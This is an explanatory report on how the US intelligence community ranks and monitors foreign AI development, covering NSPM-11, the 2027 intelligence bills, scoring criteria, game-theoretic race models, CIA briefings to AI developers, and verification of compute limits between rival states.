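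Over longer periods, ranks also influence budgets and staffing. The government requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence in 2027. ODNI uses a central library of intelligence reports to compare what the agencies have produced with what officials wanted, and the director tells the president each year how well the agencies have done.

ODNI also expects managers to suggest subjects that could move down. A new priority helps AI only if something else gives way.

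A high rank means that officials want more information about a subject, not that they have found it dangerous. The two are easy to confuse because agencies write more reports about high-ranking subjects, and the increase can make the danger seem to be growing. An official who wants to know whether Chinese AI has become more threatening should look at what the reports found rather than how many there are.

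The ranking is hard for outsiders to criticise because it is secret. The rules require officials to consider the risk of exposing their priorities, since a rival that learned them would know what the United States was not monitoring. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand receive a version, but the public does not.

### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) announced that collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector was now "a top-tier intelligence priority". Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported it in similar terms.

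The public text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was more cautious than the fact sheet. It gave officials 90 days to review the priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to AI companies and closely related industries such as chipmaking. The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office. The fact sheet may have reflected the memorandum's classified annex, or it may have described a review as if it were already a decision.

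Even at its strongest, the priority covered only theft and spying against American developers, not foreign AI as a whole. Agencies could have caught every foreign spy in a California laboratory without learning whether a Chinese model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Counterintelligence still reveals something about foreign capability, because what thieves look for suggests what their own country's developers lack.

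The priority also depended on a judgement about intent. The memorandum states that foreign governments "almost certainly aim" to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals.

### What section 4(e) of NSPM-11 covers

President Donald Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum in June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11. Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis on foreign AI, a much broader subject than foreign spying on American companies. Section 4(c) still addresses that spying by directing agencies to help willing companies protect their technology, including from malicious distillation. The new memorandum does not show whether foreign spying on AI companies is now a higher or lower priority in the secret framework.

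The order in section 4(e) doesn't specify a tier or set a deadline, although many other orders in the memorandum give officials 90 or 120 days.

| Words in section 4(e) | What they mainly concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "foreign AI technologies, across the AI technology stack" | Capability | How many advanced chips a foreign factory makes |
| "AI applications and uses" | Activity, which is evidence of both capability and intent | An army using a model to choose targets |
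| "AI governance and policies" | Purpose, and how well a state controls its AI | An order reserving scarce chips for one developer |
| "pose a threat" | Capability, intent or both | A model able to black out a city, or a plan to do so |

The White House order defines the technology stack as hardware and its infrastructure, data, models, security measures and applications. Including security is useful because the order then covers how well a foreign developer guards its models, which determines the risk of theft even in a friendly country. But the definition does not mention researchers or electricity, so an agency that followed it literally might count a rival's servers and overlook the departure of the rival's best engineers.

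Section 4(e) of the order also does not mention intentions, although American law includes them in its definition of foreign intelligence. Agencies can still study intent, because a state's AI policies and uses of AI often reveal it, and because a threat may come from what a state plans to do. But an official who read the order quickly could reasonably conclude that it was mostly about technology.

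The phrase "that pose a threat" is also grammatically ambiguous. It might apply only to governance and policies, so that agencies should follow all foreign AI technology and its uses, or to everything in the list, so that they should follow only what is threatening. The second reading would be awkward in practice, because an agency often cannot tell whether a new model is a threat until it has tested it.

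The order names no country, and the countries it covers need not be hostile. It covers threats to economic security and "strategic competitiveness" as well as national security. A French model that took customers from American companies might threaten competitiveness, as might European rules that made an American product harder to sell. Under the same section, however, the secretary of state must work with allies against the threats and share findings with them, so the president was probably thinking mainly of rivals.

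The president's order is country-neutral, but officials will specify countries when they put it into practice, and this can happen before the order reaches any analyst. If the framework's matrix still pairs issues with places, officials cannot enter "foreign AI" without deciding which places to pair it with. Agencies may also have received country names in the classified annex, which was due within 90 days of the memorandum.

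### The 2027 intelligence bills

Congress can also direct the agencies, and both of its intelligence committees wrote bills for 2027. The Senate committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. The House committee approved its version on 20 July, in a session that Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) describes as closed-door.

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) quoted its chairman, Rick Crawford, as promising "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". But much of the committee's summary of the AI measures is about the agencies' own use of AI, including more money for frontier models. Other measures would expand the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and require agencies to share more information about AI threats.

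The House provisions on open-source intelligence may do more to help monitor foreign AI than the provisions with AI in their titles. One of the open-source provisions would have agencies use public information when they plan collection. If a planner knows that a Chinese developer has published a model's parameters and a detailed paper, she can ask a human source about the developer's unreleased model instead.

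The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains several AI measures. The NSA's centre would run a three-year trial of sharing intelligence with frontier developers. Government researchers would study what might happen when an adversary's AI systems interact with those of American agencies, and whether the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a crisis.

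The committee wanted intelligence assessments before major AI exports because it knew of no formal mechanism that would get a full security assessment to the president and Congress in time, and because it thought a bad export decision would be hard to reverse. Analysts would have to judge whether the buyer's "intended and likely end uses" fit American security interests. That phrase distinguishes what a buyer says it wants from what it will probably do. The assessments would mostly concern friendly countries, since the United States already refuses many of these exports to its rivals.

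The committee wrote that adversary countries had used or illicitly acquired American AI for influence campaigns, hacking, weapons design and surveillance. It directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to ask developers to voluntarily report such misuse, as well as break-ins, sabotage and unauthorised copying of a model's abilities. Developers can see some of this activity on their own systems before any spy could report it. But they see only how foreigners use American models, which may differ from what those foreigners do with their own.

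The committee was more demanding about China's activities in the space around the Moon. It ordered a review of how well agencies collect on Chinese "plans, capabilities and operations" there, a plan to improve, and a yearly estimate of the cost for five years. The public report contains no similar order on Chinese AI, though the classified annex might. The lunar order would be a good model for one, because it covers plans and capabilities separately and requires agencies to estimate the cost of better information.

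By early December the intelligence act had become Division F of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December. Congress still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The measures described here come from the two committees' own bills, and negotiators may have changed or dropped some of them.

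### What Britain, the European Union and China publish

Britain also keeps its intelligence priorities secret, but its law has a different emphasis. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, one of the functions of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), the foreign spy agency, is to obtain information about the "actions or intentions" of people outside the British Islands. That wording leaves out capabilities, which come first in the American definition, though MI6 can hardly ignore them in practice.

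UK AISI's priorities are more public. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said the focus would be on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Because these priorities are defined by type of harm, a dangerous British model deserves the institute's attention as much as a Chinese one.

The European Union has no equivalent of the CIA and depends on its member states for secret intelligence. But in October 2023 the European Commission published a list of ten technologies critical to economic security and chose four for the earliest risk assessments: advanced chips, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. It considered how transformative each technology was, whether civilian work on it could feed into military programmes, and whether it could help governments violate human rights. The Commission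 therefore set its priorities partly by what people might do with the technologies, without naming any country.

China publishes its aims but not how it ranks them. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the intelligence services broad purposes, including protecting sovereignty, territorial integrity and economic development. The New Generation AI Development Plan of the same year called for research to track and forecast AI's development, and for a system to monitor and warn of AI security risks. Neither document shows how much effort Beijing puts into watching American developers.

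Outsiders can learn from public lists of priorities which subjects governments are willing to discuss, but little about which ones their intelligence agencies are working on. A government has good reason to leave its most sensitive target off a public list, and it may list a popular subject without reassigning any analysts to it.

### Three proposals for doing it better

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the broadest proposal in their 2021 paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulation, and that governments should invest in continuously measuring the abilities and effects of AI systems. They mainly wanted to improve policy at home, but they also wanted governments to spot dangerous new abilities early. CAISI and UK AISI now do part of this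 work.

In 2022, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues at Georgetown proposed a narrower monitoring effort, a "watchboard" for Chinese research on routes to general AI, including links between brains and computers. They had identified 30 Chinese institutions doing this research. The watchboard would follow it through public Chinese-language sources and alert officials to important advances.

The third proposal would change the framework. *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, from the think tank SCSP, recommends yearly assessments that draw on the knowledge of companies at home and in allied countries. The agencies would use these assessments to decide what to collect. They would also shift effort towards foreign technology and economic issues, particularly in China, and some of those issues would enter Tier 1 or Tier 2.

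Each of these approaches would miss something another might find. Systematic tests cannot cover a model that its developer keeps private. Chinese papers can show what scientists are attempting years before a product exists, but a watchboard that follows 30 institutions could miss an unknown company, as many observers missed DeepSeek. Secret collection might find the private model or the new company's government contract, but it costs much more and takes people away from other work.

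The proposals are compatible, and a sensible government would start with the two cheaper ones, tests and public papers. It could then use its secret sources for the questions these leave unanswered. SCSP's demand for a higher tier makes most sense at that point. An agency that raised "Chinese technology" to Tier 1 before knowing what it lacked might use secret sources to collect information that journals had already published.

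### Criteria for choosing what to watch

None of these plans fully settles which developments should come first. One way to decide is to ask how much loss the watching could prevent. If *p* is the probability that a development leads to harm, *L* is the loss if it does, *d* is the chance that watching reveals the danger in time, and *s* is the share of the loss that officials could then prevent, then

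value of watching = *p* × *d* × *s* × *L*

The hypothetical $100 billion cyberattack from earlier has a 2% chance of happening this year. If monitoring has a 30% chance of revealing it in time, and a warning would let hospitals and power companies avoid half the damage, monitoring is worth 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $300 million a year. If those organisations were going to install the same defences anyway, *s* is zero and the warning is worth nothing.

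Five practical criteria follow.

| Criterion | Question for the agency | Term it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | How bad could the result be? | *L* |
| Nearness to a threshold | How soon could the ability become dangerous? | *p* |
| Warning time | How long would officials have to respond? | *s* |
| Chance of detection | Would watching reveal something officials would not learn anyway? | *d* |
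| Effect on a decision | Would officials act differently if they knew? | *s* |

Intent has no separate row because *p* includes both intent and capability. The calculation multiplies its terms, as Singer's formula does, but uses probabilities and dollars instead of arbitrary scores.

An agency will rarely know any of these numbers well. The most useful question is often how the intelligence would affect a decision, because a decision-maker can usually answer it. Before asking a spy to risk his life to learn the size of a foreign training run, an official should be able to say what she would do if it were large and what she would do if it were small.

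### Ranking five developments

Suppose an agency hears of five developments in a rival country. A factory says it can mass-produce a much faster chip. A company releases an open-weight model that is good at hacking. An army unit tests a model that plans drone attacks. The country's leader says in a speech that AI will settle a territorial dispute. An intercepted message hints at a secret data centre.

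The agency scores each from 0 to 5 on the five criteria, though the numbers here are invented. A short warning time gets a high score because starting to monitor late would then do the most damage.

| Development | Harm | Nearness | Short warning | Detection | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip advance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Open-weight model | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 23 |
| Military trial | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
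| Leader's speech | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Secret data centre | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 19 |

An open-weight model ranks high as a monitoring priority because testers can download it the day it is released and warn hospitals about what they find. A data centre could matter more, but the monitoring agency may never find it.

Next the agency scores each development twice, once for how much watching it would reveal about the rival's capability and once for how much it would reveal about the rival's intent. The agency triples the score for whichever of the two it puts first, then adds both scores to the total.

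| Development | Evidence on capability | Evidence on intent | Capability first | Intent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 5 | 1 | 39 (1st) | 31 (3rd) |
| Secret data centre | 4 | 4 | 35 (2nd) | 35 (1st) |
| Chip advance | 5 | 1 | 30 (3rd) | 22 (5th) |
| Military trial | 3 | 5 | 29 (4th) | 33 (2nd) |
| Leader's speech | 0 | 4 | 18 (5th) | 26 (4th) |

The last two columns describe the same rival with the weights switched, which changes each total by twice the difference between its two evidence scores. The chip advance loses 8 points because the factory would reveal a lot about what the rival can build but very little about why, since almost any government would like better chips. The speech gains 8 for the opposite reason. The military trial also rises, because an army that rehearses a use of AI has spent time and money on it, which makes the trial better evidence of a plan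 than a speech is.

The secret data centre scores 35 under both weightings. A site that large would add to capability, and a government that reserved scarce chips for it and paid to hide it would be showing strong intent. The site ranks first or second under any mix of the two weightings, so the agency can agree to look for it without first settling how to weigh capability against intent.

The order of the others depends on how strongly the agency prefers one kind of evidence. If the weights for capability and intent still add up to four, the military trial ranks above the open-weight model only when intent has more than twice the weight of capability. An agency that leaned slightly towards intent would still test the model before studying the trial.

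However, adding scores has a serious fault, because it can rank a subject highly even when watching it would achieve nothing. If the chance of finding the data centre fell to zero, its total would drop by only one point, to 34, and it would keep its second and first places. Multiplying the scores would give it a total of zero. An agency that adds scores should therefore drop any subject with a zero for detection or for its effect on a decision. It need not drop a subject for a low score, because more effort might raise that score. For example, a new source in the company that supplies the cooling equipment could make the data centre much easier to find.

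The speech has the opposite problem. It scores 5 for detection because the leader gave it in public, so a translator can cover it without satellites or spies. Secret collection would be more useful if it showed whether the leader had given his generals orders that matched the speech.

The scores also go out of date at different speeds. A chip factory may keep the same score for a year, while an open-weight model could drop in priority within weeks. Once hospitals have fixed the flaws the model can exploit, further tests will change few decisions, and the agency can move its testers to the next release.

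## How monitoring affects the states being watched

A government that makes a rival's AI a top priority will eventually do things that the rival notices, such as recruiting its engineers, breaking into its networks or publicly accusing its companies. The rival may then build faster or hide more. Sometimes it may instead feel safer because the government watching it knows about its activities.

### The security dilemma

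In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself can make other states less safe, even if it means them no harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this problem in 1978. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the problem is worse when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

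Suppose that two states each want only to protect themselves.

1. The first state fears cyberattacks, so it buys 50,000 chips and trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid.
2. The second state's analysts learn about the chips and the model. The model could find flaws in their own grid just as easily, so they advise their government to prepare for an attack.
3. The second state trains a similar model, moves the work to a military site and forbids its researchers to publish.
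4. The first state's analysts now see a secret military programme where there used to be an open civilian one. They conclude that the second state was hostile all along, and their government buys more chips.

In the last step, the analysts mistake a response to their own country's purchase for evidence of an aim that predates the purchase. To avoid this, they would have to study how their own government's actions look from abroad, which intelligence officers rarely do.

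Spying can start the same cycle. An agency that wants to know what a foreign data centre is for may break into its network. An owner who discovers the intruders cannot tell whether they came to read files or to prepare to shut the data centre down. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma.

Badly designed monitoring of hostile intent can also frighten the government that runs it. In 1981 the Soviet KGB began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. Its officers in London had to count lit windows in government ministries at night and watch for blood-donation drives. Many of them did not expect an attack, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft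 in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The KGB had chosen its indicators in advance, as analysts should, but it had asked for hardly any signs that would count against its fear of an attack.

### Worst-case estimates and misplaced trust

Estimates based only on capability can drive a build-up even between states that only want to match each other. Suppose two states have 100,000 advanced chips each, and each thinks the other could have up to 50% more than it really does. If each state builds enough every year to match its highest plausible estimate of the other, both will have 150,000 chips after one year, 225,000 after two and nearly 340,000 after three. If the uncertainty were only 10%, both would have about 133,000 after three years.

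An analyst who understood that the rival wanted only equality could advise against the build-up, but that advice would be dangerous if it were wrong. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme. Soviet leaders secretly expanded theirs until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug enterprise. Western agencies had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not grasp the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

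Some Soviet scientists made the opposite mistake, believing that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991. Better monitoring would have helped both sides by exposing the Soviet programme and removing one of its scientists' reasons for continuing it.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics of American policy see a security dilemma in the pursuit of AGI. They argue that when American officials announce that China is racing to build it, the United States starts to race, and Chinese leaders who had other priorities then feel they must compete. Whether the announcement is true matters because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, the case for racing assumes that some rival is racing or soon will be. If no rival is doing either, there is no urgent need to start.

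The critics' best evidence is how little support the claim has had. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending an American race, and gives no evidence that China is racing. In April 2026 Chan was still telling Congress that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

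The idea of a race spread anyway. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) says American national security circles picture a sprint that someone will win within a few years. It proposes competing over the spread of useful AI instead. A mistaken alarm has helped produce a real contest before. The American build-up after the missile gap scare left the Soviet Union far behind, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more ICBMs than the United States, although its leaders might have wanted equality in any case.

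Defenders of the warnings can answer that Beijing responds to American actions rather than to what American officials say about China. American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, four of them plan to spend $650 billion in a year, and Washington restricts China's access to chips. Chinese leaders would notice all of this even if no American official mentioned a race. They set their 2030 goal in 2017, years before the commission made its recommendation. An American government that waited for proof of a Chinese decision might also get it too late.

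This answer is persuasive about China. No public evidence shows that Chinese leaders decided to race because of American statements, and if Chan is right, they had not decided to race at all after more than a year of such statements. It is weaker about the United States, where official advisers recommended a crash programme while one of them made a claim that their report did not support. American officials could reduce this risk when warning about China by separating what China could build from what its leaders have ordered, and giving the evidence for each.

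### When knowledge of the rival changes the best choice

Abraham and colleagues at RAND built a mathematical model of the race to build AGI. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, and neither knows the other's choice. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or losing control of the technology.

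When the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its expected benefit by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, so that *g* is 2. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two different costs.

| Country's choice | Cost 1, rival at baseline | Cost 1, rival accelerates | Cost 4, rival at baseline | Cost 4, rival accelerates |
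|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

At a cost of 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so even a perfect source in the rival's government would not change the decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 5 each when they could both have held back and got 6. At a cost of 4, each country does best by making the same choice as its rival, so knowing the rival's plans can change its decision.

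Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all the benefits and risks, so they do not put a value on intelligence, but their payoffs make it possible to do so. If *q* is the probability that the rival accelerates, a country should keep to the baseline pace when

*q* < 1 − *g*/*c*

When the cost is 4, the limit is 50%. A government that puts *q* at 60% will therefore accelerate, with an expected payoff of 2.8. If it could learn the rival's choice first, its expected payoff would be 3.6, because it would hold back in the 40% of cases where the rival held back. If the cost were 1, this information would not raise its expected payoff.

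Learning about the technology may therefore be more useful than learning about the rival. If tests showed that hurried development was more dangerous than officials in Washington had thought, their estimate of the cost might rise from 1 to 4, and their best choice would begin to depend on Beijing's plans. If Beijing had not seen or did not believe the tests, and still thought the cost was 1, it would accelerate, and Washington's best response would be to accelerate too.

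Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly whether to accelerate, until one builds AGI. Each can then promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. These promises can keep both at the baseline pace even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime. But the threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, so intelligence can become essential to a lasting agreement even when it would be of no use for a single decision.

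### The CIA's briefings to AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing secret intelligence on Chinese AI with leading American developers. Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026) and TechSpot describe how well the Post could support each part of its report.

| Part of the story | Support |
|---|---|
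| The CIA gives American AI companies intelligence on China's AI work | One current and two former officials |
| The briefings go to the main developers of language models, a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | One current and one former official |
| A new CIA unit handles the sharing | One former official |
| Congress knows about it | One current official |
| Which companies actually take part, and how detailed the intelligence is | The Post could not confirm either |

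For decades, presidents and CIA directors held that spies should protect national security, not help individual businesses. They also feared that giving stolen secrets to chosen companies would distort the market. President Barack Obama put the policy in writing in 2014. Under President Joe Biden's 2022 order, collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage "is not a legitimate objective." The CIA declined to tell the Post how the briefings fit with Biden's order.

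The briefings may fit the rules better than they seem to. Both presidents were regulating signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, not everything a human source might bring out of a Chinese company. Biden's wording also depends on the purpose of the collection, so the CIA could say that it gathered the material to protect national security and only afterwards saw that companies needed it. On the public facts, the briefings break more clearly with custom than with the text of the order.

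The custom had exceptions. TechSpot reports that during the Cold War the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. But those contractors built weapons for the government, whereas AI developers sell mostly to the public.

David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, wants to end the US ban on economic espionage. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), he argues that the ban made sense when governments produced most of the technology that mattered to security, but that private companies now produce much of it. He cites a count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. The count is good evidence that American restraint did not stop China, but it is not evidence that stolen Chinese secrets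 would greatly help American developers, who are ahead on most tests.

China objected the day after the Post published its story. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China was "gravely concerned", accused American intelligence agencies of stealing trade secrets, and promised to protect Chinese businesses (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*, 2026). She did not announce any retaliation or mention China's own espionage.

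The dispute had begun on 8 September, when Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had expanded its spying to Chinese companies working on AI and chips. The same day, other American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports that Ellis's remarks raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, argues that Washington could now treat anything in which China becomes competitive as a threat. This reading is hostile but has some basis, since President Trump's June order on foreign AI covers threats to "strategic competitiveness".

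### Can outsiders tell warning from commercial spying?

Mao accuses American agencies of "blurring the boundary between security and competition", according to the translation in Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026). The boundary is hard to see from outside because collection looks the same whether it serves security or competition. If Chinese officials caught a CIA source inside a chip company, they could not tell from the stolen files whether the CIA wanted to warn the president or help Nvidia.

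What an agency passes on is better evidence of its purpose.

| Intelligence passed to an American developer | Use as a warning | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spies want the parameters of its next model | High, because it can guard them | Low |
| A Chinese model is close to a dangerous level of hacking ability | High, because it can help customers prepare | Some, because it shows a competitor's progress |
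| A Chinese developer spent a year on a training method that failed | Low | High, because it can avoid the same mistake |
| A Chinese developer has found a cheaper way to train models | Some, because other states may soon need fewer chips | High, because it can copy the method |

Beijing cannot see which of these the CIA shares, and some items serve both purposes. A government that wanted to show it was only giving warnings could publish as much as possible, because intelligence that everyone can read gives no company a private advantage. It could also brief hospitals and power companies, which would suffer in a cyberattack but do not compete with Chinese AI developers. These steps would make its claim more believable but would not prove what it said in secret briefings.

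Suspicion could also make China harder to monitor. Chinese developers who think their secrets are reaching American competitors have good reason to publish less, keep their best models private and limit their researchers' contacts abroad. These changes would also suggest a secret race to AGI, so an analyst who saw them would have to ask whether American spying had caused them.

### How monitoring can calm a rivalry

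Good monitoring can also replace worst-case guesses. In the example of the two states with 100,000 chips each, reducing the uncertainty from 50% to 10% prevented most of the build-up without changing either state's aims.

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, since a government can be more open about its AI programme without speeding it up.

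The United States and the Soviet Union gradually accepted being watched. In 1955 Khrushchev rejected President Dwight Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial photography, which he regarded as spying. But by 1972 each side had decided that it was safer if the other could check, and in that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification, mainly satellites, or to conceal things to defeat them.

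Barnett describes how states could check that limits on AI are being followed. They would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Equipment at the data centres would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing too much else. If states did not trust this equipment, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they were off, but would lose the economic benefits of running them.

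Inspections need not be perfect to deter cheating. If inspectors had a 20% chance of discovering a secret training run each month, and the run took six months, they would have a 74% chance of discovering it before it finished. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty is therefore a better argument for inspections than an example of rivals restraining themselves in the face of a shared danger, which is how Abraham and colleagues cite it.

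AI inspections would be unusually intrusive. In the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. The CIA's briefings make inspections harder to negotiate because they give Beijing more reason to fear that American inspectors' findings would reach American companies.

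*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing too much about a rival's progress could make a catastrophe more likely, because competitors would spend less on safety. A developer that learns it is two weeks behind, for example, may be tempted to skip its final tests. Governments would therefore do better to exchange proof that they are keeping to agreed limits than ongoing reports on how close each is to AGI.

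### Why a state may still hide its progress

A state that reveals the location of its most important data centre to a rival also gives the rival a target. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side does better by sabotaging the other. In the collection, Karl Mueller lists both concealing AGI facilities and transparency among the ways to prevent an attack. Transparency can reassure a rival that might otherwise strike out of fear, but a government cannot fully conceal a facility while being transparent about it.

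Weak states have reason to hide their weakness. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, but he left some doubt about whether it had, partly to deter Iran. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in the mistaken belief that he still had them. A government with few AI chips might likewise prefer its rivals to overestimate the number, but it would risk being attacked because of that overestimate.

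The prospect of limits on AI gives states another reason to hide chips. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile compute beforehand so they still have unmonitored AI after it takes effect. They may also keep inspectors out of military data centres and classified research programmes, even if nothing forbidden is happening there. He thinks inspectors have one advantage, because so few researchers can advance the leading models that a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

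Because peaceful states have many reasons to hide things, secrecy is weak evidence of hostile intent. Suppose 90% of hostile states and 70% of peaceful ones would conceal a military data centre. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance that a state was hostile, and then discovered it had a hidden military data centre, should raise her estimate only to about 24%.
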